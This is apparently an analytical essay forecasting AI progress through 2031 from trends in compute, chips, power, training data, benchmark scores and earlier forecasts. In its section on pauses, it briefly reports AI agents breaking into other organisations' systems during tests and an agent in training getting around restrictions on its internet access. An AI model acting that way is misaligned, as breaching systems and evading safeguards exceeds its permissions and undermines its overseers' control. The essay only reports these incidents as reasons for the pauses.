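The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024. It grew roughly sixfold in 2023, when ChatGPT had created a rush for chips and Nvidia had just begun to ship its H100. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they are not statistically significant. They may only reflect a lull between chip generations, because Nvidia had not recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips by July.

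More recent figures suggest the opposite. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of the Google-designed chips Broadcom ships doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, though this covers only one supplier and one quarter of growth.

Counting calculations per second may also understate what the new chips can do. Running an AI agent depends heavily on how fast a chip can move data in and out of memory and to other chips. On an index that includes both, the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6x in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6x. Faster data movement also speeds up the millions of attempts in reinforcement learning.

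Customers would buy more of the output of AI models if they could. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that demand for it was growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. In October, Microsoft cut its spending plan for 2026 by $5 billion because suppliers were delivering capacity late.

Because AI chips have been taking factory capacity from other products, their growth is the product of three factors:

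growth of AI computing power = growth of total production × growth of AI's share × improvement per chip

If total production grows 20% a year and each chip improves by 30% a year, AI's share of TSMC's most advanced capacity has to grow 1.6x a year for AI computing power to grow 2.5x a year. The share would rise from 50% in late 2026 to 80% a year later and 100% in the spring of 2028. After that, AI computing power could grow only 1.56x a year, however much anyone is willing to pay. If total production grew 40% a year instead of 20%, the share would reach 100% only about eight months later.

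In practice the slowdown would be less sudden. Makers of phones and laptops would bid for some of the remaining capacity, so growth would start to fall before 2028, and larger improvements per chip would reduce the slowdown. More factories would raise the limit, but they take a long time to build and equip, and ASML can make only a limited number of the machines they need. Factories that companies commit to in 2027 will therefore mostly affect the models of the 2030s.

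Memory is already scarce. Only three companies still supply DRAM, the main type of working memory, and Jefferies calls their power to raise prices unprecedented. Intel blamed a memory shortage for a weak forecast in October 2026, even though its data centre revenue had risen 78%. For now, the shortage makes AI chips more expensive and leaves less memory for other products.

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, which limits how long they can keep outgrowing the chip supply. If they started from 25% at the end of that year and their compute kept growing 4x a year while the world total grew 2.5x, they would use all of it before the end of 2028. If their compute grew 3x a year, they would use about 43% by the end of 2028. Growth of 4x a year can't last that long, because Google and Meta also want chips for their own models, and many businesses use AI compute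 for other purposes.

These calculations would no longer hold if there were a war over Taiwan. According to 80,000 Hours, an invasion would probably destroy most of TSMC's factories and cut off the supply of AI chips, though developers could continue for a while with the chips they already had. In February 2025, forecasters on Metaculus put the chance of an invasion before 2030 at 25%.

### Electricity

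AI computing draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, about as much as New York State (Epoch AI's *AI data centers*). Epoch AI's September 2026 ranking puts the largest site, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, at about 946 megawatts, close to the output of a large nuclear reactor. The record for computing power at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, when a Google site held it with the equivalent of 80,000 H100 chips. By June 2025, an Amazon site for Anthropic held it with the equivalent of 300,000 (Epoch AI).

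Demand for electricity grows more slowly than computing power because newer chips do more computation per watt. OpenAI, for example, tripled its power capacity in both 2024 and 2025, while its computing power grew about fourfold a year (Epoch AI). If the power of the largest site doubles every year, it will reach 10 gigawatts in early 2030. That is Epoch AI's figure for the largest training run of that year.

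80,000 Hours estimates that AI chips will use at least 4% of American electricity by 2028 even if chip sales stay at their current level, and that another tenfold expansion by 2030 would bring this to 40% or more. If AI computing power instead grows more slowly, at 2.5x a year, and efficiency improves as it did at OpenAI, power use would grow about 1.9x a year, from 4% of American electricity in 2028 to 14% in 2030 and 26% in 2031. The United States would then have to add about a quarter of its present supply within a few years.

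The price of this electricity is a minor concern compared with delays in getting it. Epoch AI's forecast of a $200 billion cluster for the largest run of 2030 works out to about $20 billion per gigawatt. With a six-year life and 10% interest, $20 billion of hardware costs about $4.6 billion a year. Running it around the clock takes 8.8 billion kilowatt-hours a year, which cost about $0.6 billion at an assumed price of seven cents each. If the price of power doubled, the total cost would rise by 12%. If the hardware sat idle for six months waiting for a connection, the owner would lose $2.3 billion, which would buy nearly four years of electricity.

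Developers will therefore pay two or three times the normal price for power that is available now, so off-grid power can make sense even where the grid is cheaper. But money can't remove every delay. Edelman and Ho estimate that a power plant takes two to three years to build. Regulators can also block it, and skilled workers are scarce. These delays are shorter than those for chip factories, so electricity is more likely to delay particular sites from 2028 onwards than to limit how fast the whole industry grows.

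### Training data

Public human-written text may run out as early as 2027, but for work that a program can check, models' own correct solutions can replace much of it. 80,000 Hours considers such data better than most of the internet because it contains every step of the reasoning. Producing it takes computing power, so a shortage of text increases demand for chips. For long, messy work, models may have to learn from years of use, and a developer can't shorten those years by buying more chips.

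### Pauses, calls for restraint and limits on data centres

Companies and governments can also decide to slow AI down even with enough money, chips and power. Forecasts of these inputs leave out such decisions, which companies began making in 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face's systems during a test. OpenAI then paused part of the reinforcement learning of its newest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic, whose models had broken into three organisations during tests, paused its riskier training tasks for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

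A longer interruption followed in September, when an agent in training at OpenAI got around restrictions on its internet access. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI paused training of its latest models and would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. According to Reuters, OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its set limits in tests.

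Pauses of this length hardly affect a five-year forecast. When the time horizon doubles every four months, a two-week pause loses about an eighth of a doubling. Data centres also keep growing during a pause, so a developer can restart with more chips. A six-month pause would delay later models by at most about six months. A lasting limit on how fast developers may scale up would have a much larger effect, because the shortfall would grow every year. If it halved the rate of progress from 2027 to 2031, it would remove half of the doublings in those years.

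Amodei's call in September for the leading companies to pace development together would lead in that direction, but the companies have not agreed on a limit, and President Trump has said the United States will not be "putting on brakes". A company that slows down alone also risks losing customers and investors to its competitors, which makes voluntary restraint hard to sustain. But the pauses of 2026 were all responses to something the models had done. More capable models can cause more serious incidents, so continued progress makes restraint more likely. If enough people become alarmed and stop the trend, forecasts that extrapolate it will be wrong.

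Local opposition to data centres takes longer to have an effect. After the November elections, investors worried that tighter state rules could delay construction. Developers can move to other states or abroad, but moving also takes time. The United States matters most because 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up there.

### What to watch until 2028

By the end of 2028, four published figures should make it fairly clear whether the inputs are still growing at their recent rates. The middle column extends those rates from late 2026, except for revenue, where it shows the amount needed for the next tenfold increase in compute. The last column gives the analysts' forecast for capex, the chip supply after AI has taken over TSMC's advanced capacity, and rough guesses for revenue and power.

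| Figure for late 2028 | Growth continues | Growth has slowed |
|---|---|---|
| Capex of the four companies for the year | about $2.1 trillion | about $1.2 trillion |
| Yearly revenue of the leading AI developers | $450–810 billion | under $300 billion |
| Computing power of AI chips sold, compared with late 2026 | 6x | 2.4x |
| Power capacity of the largest site | about 4 gigawatts | under 2 gigawatts |

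The figures may move in different directions, and the pattern would help to identify the cause of a slowdown. If capital spending keeps rising while chip sales level off and the price of renting a chip goes up, chip factories are the limit, and growth could recover when new ones open. If rental prices fall and finished data centres stand partly empty, customers aren't paying enough to justify the next increase in spending, and more factories wouldn't help. If chips are sold but sit in storage, the limit is a shortage of electricity.

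The supply of chips after 2030 can be estimated earlier than any of this. A factory must be under way by about 2027 to produce chips in 2031, so TSMC's construction plans and ASML's order book for 2027 will show how much growth is physically possible at the end of the five-year period.

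## Which past rate to extrapolate, and whether it has changed

Even if money, chips and electricity keep growing as they have, a forecaster must still choose which past rate of improvement to extend. AI has improved at different speeds in different years and at different companies, and those differences compound over five years.

### One starting value at four rates

In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR calculated that the 50% time horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023, and every 89 days since 2024. The UK AI Security Institute later found a doubling time of 4.2 months for the 80% horizon in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), and Anthropic gave about the same figure in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026).

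The table starts from a horizon of 16 hours in September 2026 and extends it at each rate. A working year is 2,000 hours.

| Doubling time | Month-long tasks | Year-long tasks | Horizon in September 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days (since 2019) | July 2028 | June 2030 | 5 working years |
| 131 days (since 2023) | December 2027 | March 2029 | 126 working years |
| 4 months (later readings) | November 2027 | January 2029 | 260 working years |
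| 89 days (since 2024) | July 2027 | May 2028 | 12,000 working years |

The fastest and slowest rates give dates for month-long tasks that are only a year apart, but their horizons for 2031 differ by a factor of about 2,400. Nobody could test a model on a task of 12,000 working years, so the last column only shows how far the rates diverge. The choice of which past period to extrapolate can matter more than the choice of theory. In the equations of Whitfill and colleagues, halving the growth of compute now would lengthen a four-month doubling time to eight months and shorten the 2031 horizon by a factor of about 180.

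A recent period is more relevant to the near future, but it contains fewer models, so one bad measurement matters more. Suppose the newest model's horizon is measured at twice its true length, and a forecaster draws a line from the first model to the last. The error adds one doubling to the measured period and 5/w doublings to a five-year forecast, where w is the length of the period in years. The forecast therefore overstates five-year growth by a factor of 1.6 with seven years of data and 5.7 with two. Fitting a line through all the models reduces the error, but short periods remain more sensitive to bad measurements.

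A total can also grow faster each year when each of its parts grows at a steady rate. Todd noticed this in the revenue of the leading AI companies (without Google's Gemini), which grew 3.2x in 2024, 4.7x in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8x in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing 3x to 4x a year and Anthropic 10x, so the combined growth rate moved towards Anthropic's as Anthropic's share of revenue rose. If one company earns $90 and grows 3.5x a year while another earns $10 and grows 10x, their combined revenue grows 4.2x in the first year, 5.1x in the second and 6.6x in the third. The 8x rate also came from only a few months of data, and the annual rate over the first nine months of 2026 was 5.5x.

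### The change of pace in 2024

Progress on the ECI has clearly changed pace once. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before, which implies an earlier rate of about eight points a year. A later Epoch AI estimate, with data up to September 2026, is 14 points a year since September 2024. GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, so the best score in 2031 would be about 207 at the old rate and 237 to 242 at the newer ones. With unchanged methods, a developer would need nearly four tenfold increases in training compute to make up the 35-point difference between 207 and 242.

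As a rule of thumb, five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. Eight points a year therefore means a doubling every seven and a half months, and 15 points a year means one every four months. These are close to the horizon's older and newer doubling times. The two measures probably reflect the same speedup, but they don't confirm it independently, because the rule comes from models that have scores on both.

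A forecaster who can place a break anywhere in a trend will usually find some date at which the slope seems to change, even if the data are a straight line plus random noise. The standard statistical test assumes that the forecaster chose the date before looking at the data, so it overstates the evidence for such a break. Data from after someone has announced the break provide a fairer test.

The 2024 break has passed that test so far. Epoch AI found it in data that ended in December 2025, and progress has continued at about the new rate since. From GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the best score rose 17 points, or about 16 points a year. But the same figures show no second acceleration among the best public models in the past year.

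### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

The main evidence for a second acceleration comes from inside Anthropic, where METR worked from 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR published its assessment on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR used the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, held about 15 interviews, and studied data on training compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models but didn't pay it.

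METR measured progress with the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen an estimated 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analyzing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR's overall estimate is about 2 times, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3, and applies only to well-specified tasks.

The result depends on which models and periods are compared. METR got only 1.4x when it included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR: Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Infobae reports METR's caveat that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case part of the apparent acceleration is a return to normal.

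Unreleased models also raise the estimate. Anthropic had reported an acceleration of 1.7x in the documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model, and METR's figure is higher because it includes newer internal models. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three of these between July and October. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says that a single step up with Mythos, and no other change of pace, could explain the public models alone. The internal models make that harder to believe, but outsiders can't test them.

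METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI's help with research accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. On a logarithmic scale, 80% of a doubling is a factor of 2^0.8, or about 1.7. Lifland and colleagues based their November forecasts on this figure. AI's contribution would be about 1.2x if the total acceleration were 1.3x, and about 2.4x if it were 3x.

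Even if training compute is ruled out as the cause of the acceleration, compute for experiments, research staff and spending on data could still explain it. Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, which finds that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. The analysis doesn't settle how much is due to AI. METR saw figures on several of these inputs and may have had good reasons to give them less weight.

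The public cannot check those reasons, because Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information and removed most of the key evidence. METR could disclose only that this had happened and which findings depended on the missing material. It also warned that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and a news story by Chan and Huamani on NewsBreak (2026) mentions some disagreement within METR's team. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat reproduces. He argued that revealing what drives the speed-up would show competitors how to go faster, and he promised that Anthropic would release its own report within weeks. The 80% figure is therefore the judgement of well-informed outsiders, and it deserves less confidence than a result that others can reproduce.

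Staff surveys add little evidence. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that the company had surveyed too few of its staff, asked questions that were too coarse, and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR has had similar doubts about its own spring survey (METR, 2026), in which respondents thought AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable a year later. METR's own staff gave the lowest answers of any group, possibly because they knew that people had overestimated AI's help in the past.

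The precise size of the acceleration matters for Anthropic's safety policy, which treats AI doubling the pace of progress as a warning sign. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic said publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The central estimate in the private version was just below two, and METR derived 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says it is plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. An estimate with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is too imprecise to distinguish 1.97 from 2.

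### A single jump or a lasting change

An exceptionally good model can make a trend look steeper even if the pace hasn't changed. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart to look for such a jump. On METR's fit, the scores of Anthropic's models now rise 29 points a year, which implies about 15 a year before October 2025. Several combinations of jump and slope would produce the same gain of 29 points over the past year:

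| What happened | Gain in the next year | Gain in the next five years |
|---|---|---|
| The slope rose to 29 points a year | 29 | 145 |
| One jump of 14 points, with the slope still 15 | 15 | 75 |
| One jump of 4 points, and the slope rose to 25 | 25 | 125 |

METR's analysis counts against the second row. The third row is close to dprkay's view that Mythos brought a substantial jump and that the slope then rose to about 1.63 times its old value. dprkay also expects some delay between a model's arrival and its effect on research. If so, Mythos's help with research can't explain an improvement that arrived with Mythos.

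The slope could also have risen for a reason that won't recur. In the thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist compares the ECI trends of individual companies. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's rate of improvement didn't change that year, but it doubled in late 2025. Each company sped up once, and the industry as a whole never reached four times its original pace. People attribute Anthropic's acceleration to help from AI agents, but nobody explained OpenAI's that way, because the agents of 2024 were too weak.

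nostalgebraist suspects that both accelerations came from large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which Anthropic adopted later. Anthropic would then have caught up with a change that OpenAI had already made, and there would be little reason to expect another doubling. METR's finding that other causes mattered in late 2025 fits this account. Its guess that AI's help became the main cause by October 2026 does not, and most of the evidence for that guess is secret.

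### OpenAI's pretraining data

OpenAI has published evidence of a much sharper change. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes that developers compare models by how well they predict text after pretraining. It uses log-perplexity, the average of −log(p), where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. A perfect predictor would score 0. On OpenAI's test, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, the typical probability of the right token rose from 37% to 40%.

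Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models. It fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that one model began producing groundbreaking mathematics at a log-perplexity of about 0.76, and that Pachocki expects more new abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

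However, the new rate can't last until 2031. Five years at 0.156 a year would take a score of 0.76 to −0.02, whereas the old rate would take it to 0.65. Log-perplexity can't fall below zero, and the real limit is higher because nobody could predict every token of text that people have yet to write. The curve therefore has to flatten at some point, though capabilities could still improve a great deal before it does.

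OpenAI attributes the acceleration mainly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only partly to automation. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* notes that OpenAI's pretraining scores barely moved over the nearly three years from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2. Most of OpenAI's progress in those years came from reasoning and other training after pretraining. The company may now be catching up after years of neglecting pretraining. If so, the current pace is a poor guide to the next five years.

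Part of the change could also come from the measurement. OpenAI has changed how it divides text into tokens since GPT-4, which can change the score per token even if the model is no better. The test text is a small sample from OpenAI's own codebase, and newer models may predict it better because they were trained on more code like it. Mowshowitz reports that Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts this.

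Capability isn't rising seven times as fast, even if the loss is falling that quickly. GPT-6 Astra came out seven months after the break, and its ECI score was about on the trend since 2024. Pretraining is only one source of capability, and a lower loss may take time to improve what models can do.

### Shorter horizons on real work

Naam argues that the tests themselves are misleading. He derives an 80% horizon of 16 minutes at OpenAI from its monthly data on its agents' success at research tasks, and one of nine minutes at Google from a similar Google DeepMind chart covering one period. He says that horizons inferred from ECI scores are 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure and 41 times as long as the Google figure. He concludes that forecasters should use data from real work instead of extrapolating test results.

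Unlike METR's older, self-contained tasks, a researcher's request may be vague or impossible, or depend on decisions that nobody wrote down, and the tools may fail. Researchers also give better models harder and messier jobs, so the success rate on tasks of a given length can stay flat even as models improve.

Part of Naam's gap comes from his choice of comparison. His figures imply test horizons of about nine hours for OpenAI's models and six for Google's, which he inferred from ECI scores. The 80% horizon on METR's chart was three to four hours. Using METR's figure instead, the gap is 11x to 15x at OpenAI and 20x to 27x at Google. METR also timed people who were new to each project, and Naam notes that an expert might finish the same task up to ten times as fast. If OpenAI's task lengths refer to its own researchers' time, a three-hour task on METR's scale might count as 18 minutes at OpenAI.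 Most of OpenAI's gap could therefore come from timing different people. The same adjustment would leave a gap of two or three times at Google.

An 80% horizon is also very sensitive to failures unrelated to task length. Suppose a model would have a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 3.5 hours without such failures, but 15% of requests fail whatever it does, because they are impossible or a tool breaks. To succeed 80% of the time overall, the model has to complete 94% of the remaining tasks (0.80/0.85). On the same logistic curve, it can do so only for tasks of up to about 46 minutes. If 20% of requests failed this way, it would have no 80% horizon. Naam adjusts OpenAI's figure for this problem and says that the uncertainty doesn't change his conclusions much, but a modest error in the adjustment could change the horizon severalfold.

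None of this makes the models more useful to OpenAI than its data show. A company that wants to give a model a day's work cares how often the model will finish it, whatever the reason for a failure. Naam is right that a test horizon of several hours is weak evidence of how often it will.

For a forecast, though, the growth rate matters more than the gap. Naam acknowledges that exponential growth would close a 100-fold gap in about seven doublings, or a little over two years if each takes four months. His more important claim is that between June and October, the 80% horizon at OpenAI grew much more slowly than the METR trend. If that slower growth continued, AI would take far longer to become reliable at long jobs.

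OpenAI's own figures can also be read as matching the METR trend. The share of two- to four-hour tasks that its agents completed rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, which multiplies the odds of success by 2.9. If the success curve is as steep as the one in the example above, the horizon doubled about 1.7 times in those seven months, or once every 4.2 months. A flatter or steeper curve would give a somewhat different rate.

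Growth may have been fast in spring and slow after June, or agents may have improved on long tasks while a constant share of other failures held the 80% horizon down. Four months is too short to tell which, since even the METR trend predicts only one doubling in that time. Naam's evidence shows that test horizons overstate what AI can reliably do at work, but it covers too little time to show that improvement at work is slower.

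### Measurements that would settle the question

Another year of scores would make it much clearer whether Anthropic's models made a one-time jump or are now improving faster. They should gain about 15 points by late 2027 if there was only a jump, or about 29 if their rate of improvement has doubled. The two forecasts would differ by seven points after six months. Anthropic would need to report scores for both released and unreleased models, and date each model by when its training ended. Otherwise, a longer wait before release could look like slower progress.

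Scores from other companies would help identify the cause. If AI assistants are now the main reason for the acceleration, OpenAI and Google should also speed up once they have assistants as good as Anthropic's. If the cause was the late arrival of reinforcement learning, OpenAI's models should show no second acceleration, because OpenAI went through that change in 2024. OpenAI's pretraining data are weak evidence of a second change, but its public ECI scores don't yet show one.

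To separate AI's help from other inputs, a company could publish monthly figures for experiment compute, research staff and spending on data alongside its models' scores. It could also run a trial in which randomly chosen research groups use the newest model for a few months while the rest use an older one. A difference in how much the groups improved their models would be better evidence than a survey, but the company would have to withhold its best tool from some of its researchers.

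The perplexity data need an independent test text that no developer has trained on, scored per character instead of per token so that changes in how models divide text into tokens can't affect the result. To measure how fast AI is improving at real work, OpenAI or Google could save a few hundred of its researchers' requests, including the vague ones, and give the same requests to each new model. Reviewers would then judge the results without knowing which model produced them, so that harder requests and changing expectations couldn't hide an improvement.

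## How earlier forecasts of AI progress turned out

Many earlier forecasts of AI progress gave dates that have already passed. The forecasters made different mistakes about computing power, test scores and useful work, so they were not consistently too cautious or too excited.

### Forecasts of computing power

*AI and Compute*, a 2018 analysis by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, then at OpenAI, found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, which is more than 11-fold growth a year. They thought it would be a mistake to assume that this would soon stop. Ryan Carey replied the same year, in an essay for the research group AI Impacts, that rising costs would end the trend within about a decade at most. In 2022, Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimated that, on the old trend,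 the largest training run would have cost as much as the entire US GDP by about 2026. They concluded that progress could not keep relying on compute alone.

The critics were right that compute could not keep doubling every 3.4 months. According to Epoch AI, training compute has grown about 4x a year since 2010. From 2018 to 2024, that rate multiplies compute by about 4,100, while doubling every 3.4 months would have multiplied it by about 2.4 million. The earlier trend line was so steep partly because it ended at AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system that used far more compute than most models of its time.

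However, even if one rate of growth is unaffordable, much growth may still be possible at a lower rate. Compute growth of 4x a year stayed affordable for much longer, because spending on training had to rise only two- or threefold a year and investors were willing to pay. Epoch AI notes that extending the 2020 trend would have predicted the size of the largest training run of 2024 reasonably accurately. This test was done in hindsight, but it covers four years, longer than most real forecasts of AI.

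CSET argued in a later brief that larger budgets were bringing sharply diminishing returns. Raising the compute budget from $10 million to $100 million had increased the share of AI-written programs that passed their tests from about 65% to 75%. CSET projected about 80% for $1 billion and only 90% for $1 trillion. These projections were too low because they assumed that methods would stay the same. People had already found better ways to use existing models, and the best results exceeded the projected numbers. CSET also saw signs that compute for the largest models was growing more slowly, though Epoch AI later put the growth for language models at 5x a year since 2020.

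### The 2016 survey and the 2022 tournament

AI researchers have not always underestimated progress. In 2016, Katja Grace led a survey of 352 of them on when AI would reach each of 32 milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared their answers with events about six years later, after ChatGPT had appeared, and judged the forecasts "just right" overall. By then, AI could write high school essays but still could not fold laundry or master Angry Birds.

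The next large test went worse. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make predictions more accurate, ran a tournament with 169 participants. Some were experts in the subjects of the questions, and others were superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what actually happened:

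| What AI achieved | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The superforecasters gave these outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for the experts. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, so general caution about technology doesn't explain these low probabilities. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50.

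Across all 38 questions that had been settled, individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of many forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual forecast, but it did not clearly beat trend extension. This provides some support for extrapolation as a baseline, but most of the questions were not about AI, and the rules did well partly because many questions concerned rare events or quantities that change slowly.

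### Forecasts for 2025

Forecasters who followed AI closely did much better over a single year. The AI Digest, a publication about AI progress, asked its readers in late 2024 and early 2025 to predict the state of AI at the end of 2025. Half of the 421 respondents expected AI to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, so they expected much faster progress than the general public did. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports the results. In the table, the starting scores for RE-Bench, SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath include o3, which OpenAI announced while the survey was open.

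| Question | Start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, research engineering (human experts = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, programming | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
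| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The median forecast was almost exactly right on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. The largest miss was on Cybench, where some respondents had expected companies to avoid reporting high scores because strong hacking skills would attract scrutiny. OpenAI also raised its rating of its models' chemical, biological and nuclear risk to "high", which respondents had given only a 30% chance, perhaps partly for similar reasons.

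Faulty problems may be why the forecast for SWE-bench Verified was too high. Epoch AI doubted this because separate analyses had suggested that only 5% to 10% of the problems were faulty. But in February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, or 16%, which could account for much of the gap between 80.9% and a perfect score.

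Revenue was nearly double the forecast, and the outdated starting figure given in the survey explains only part of the error. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple. Tripling from the true figure of about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024 would have brought it to $19.2 billion, but it grew 4.8-fold.

### Forecasts for 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of AI scientists, economists, industry leaders, policy researchers and superforecasters every month. Benjamin Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, scored his own forecasts and those of other groups in October 2026. The table combines his results with the panel's.

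| Forecast for the end of 2026 | Predicted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score (Todd, August 2025) | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score (Todd) | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon (median expert, spring 2026) | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May |
| Revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic (superforecasters) | $90 billion | $100 billion by July |
| Revenue rate of all leading AI developers (Todd) | $225 billion | just over $100 billion by October |

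Todd had expected FrontierMath scores to reach 97% only in 2030. He was also more optimistic than most of the panel about LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted in late 2025 that the best score on the test's hard section would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% on one set of problems soon after the survey closed.

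That miss was less bad than it looks, because the set had only 15 problems. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that four earlier models had each solved one, for three different problems in total. GPT-5.2 solved five, five times as many as any earlier model, but the number of problems that at least one model had solved rose only from three to five. Even so, models took only weeks to reach a score that the median expert had expected in five years.

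New measurements overtook the forecast for the time horizon almost as quickly. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that METR added Claude Mythos Preview, at 3 hours and 6 minutes, before the survey closed. Todd had predicted six hours by the end of the year and considers this on track, but the best published measurement in September was only three to four hours.

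His revenue forecast was probably too high, since the total would have to double in about three months to reach it. But he was right, along with most forecasters, that AI would not have large effects on GDP or employment by now.

### Open mathematical problems

Forecasters did worst on research mathematics. In December 2024, a survey asked more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences when AI would solve an important open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054, according to Todd. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports more optimism from a different group of experts, whose median forecast was a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or contribute substantially to a solution, by 2040. Todd gave only a 7% chance that it would happen by the end of 2027.

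In September 2026, OpenAI claimed to have solved one of the Millennium problems. Mathematicians have not yet formally confirmed the solution, and Todd expects that this could take years, so the forecasts about these problems are not settled. But there is firmer evidence that AI can solve open problems. Epoch AI keeps a collection of 50 unsolved research problems whose solutions a program can check, and 80,000 Hours notes that in September it listed six as solved by AI. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, was one of the few people who had predicted such progress, in a July 2025 forecast that Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy".

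### When AI would match human forecasters

People have also made forecasts about AI's ability to forecast. In 2025, the statistician Nate Silver thought AI would need 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected one to two years, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future*. In July 2026, the institute announced that AI had probably matched skilled forecasters on the institute's own benchmark (de Neufville, 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). De Neufville had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions.

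*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a separate contest run by the forecasting site Metaculus. Ten professional forecasters finished ahead of a team of the ten best AI systems, but the gap was small enough that it could easily be due to chance. Four of the professionals individually beat every AI system. Cowen's forecast therefore looks much better than Silver's, even if the best people remain slightly ahead.

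In earlier results of the same contest, the professionals' lead over AI grew from 11.3 points in the third quarter of 2024 to 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Anyone extrapolating from those results would have wrongly predicted that AI would fall further behind. The lead shrank to 1.25 points by the spring of 2026 and to 0.26 by summer.

### AI 2027

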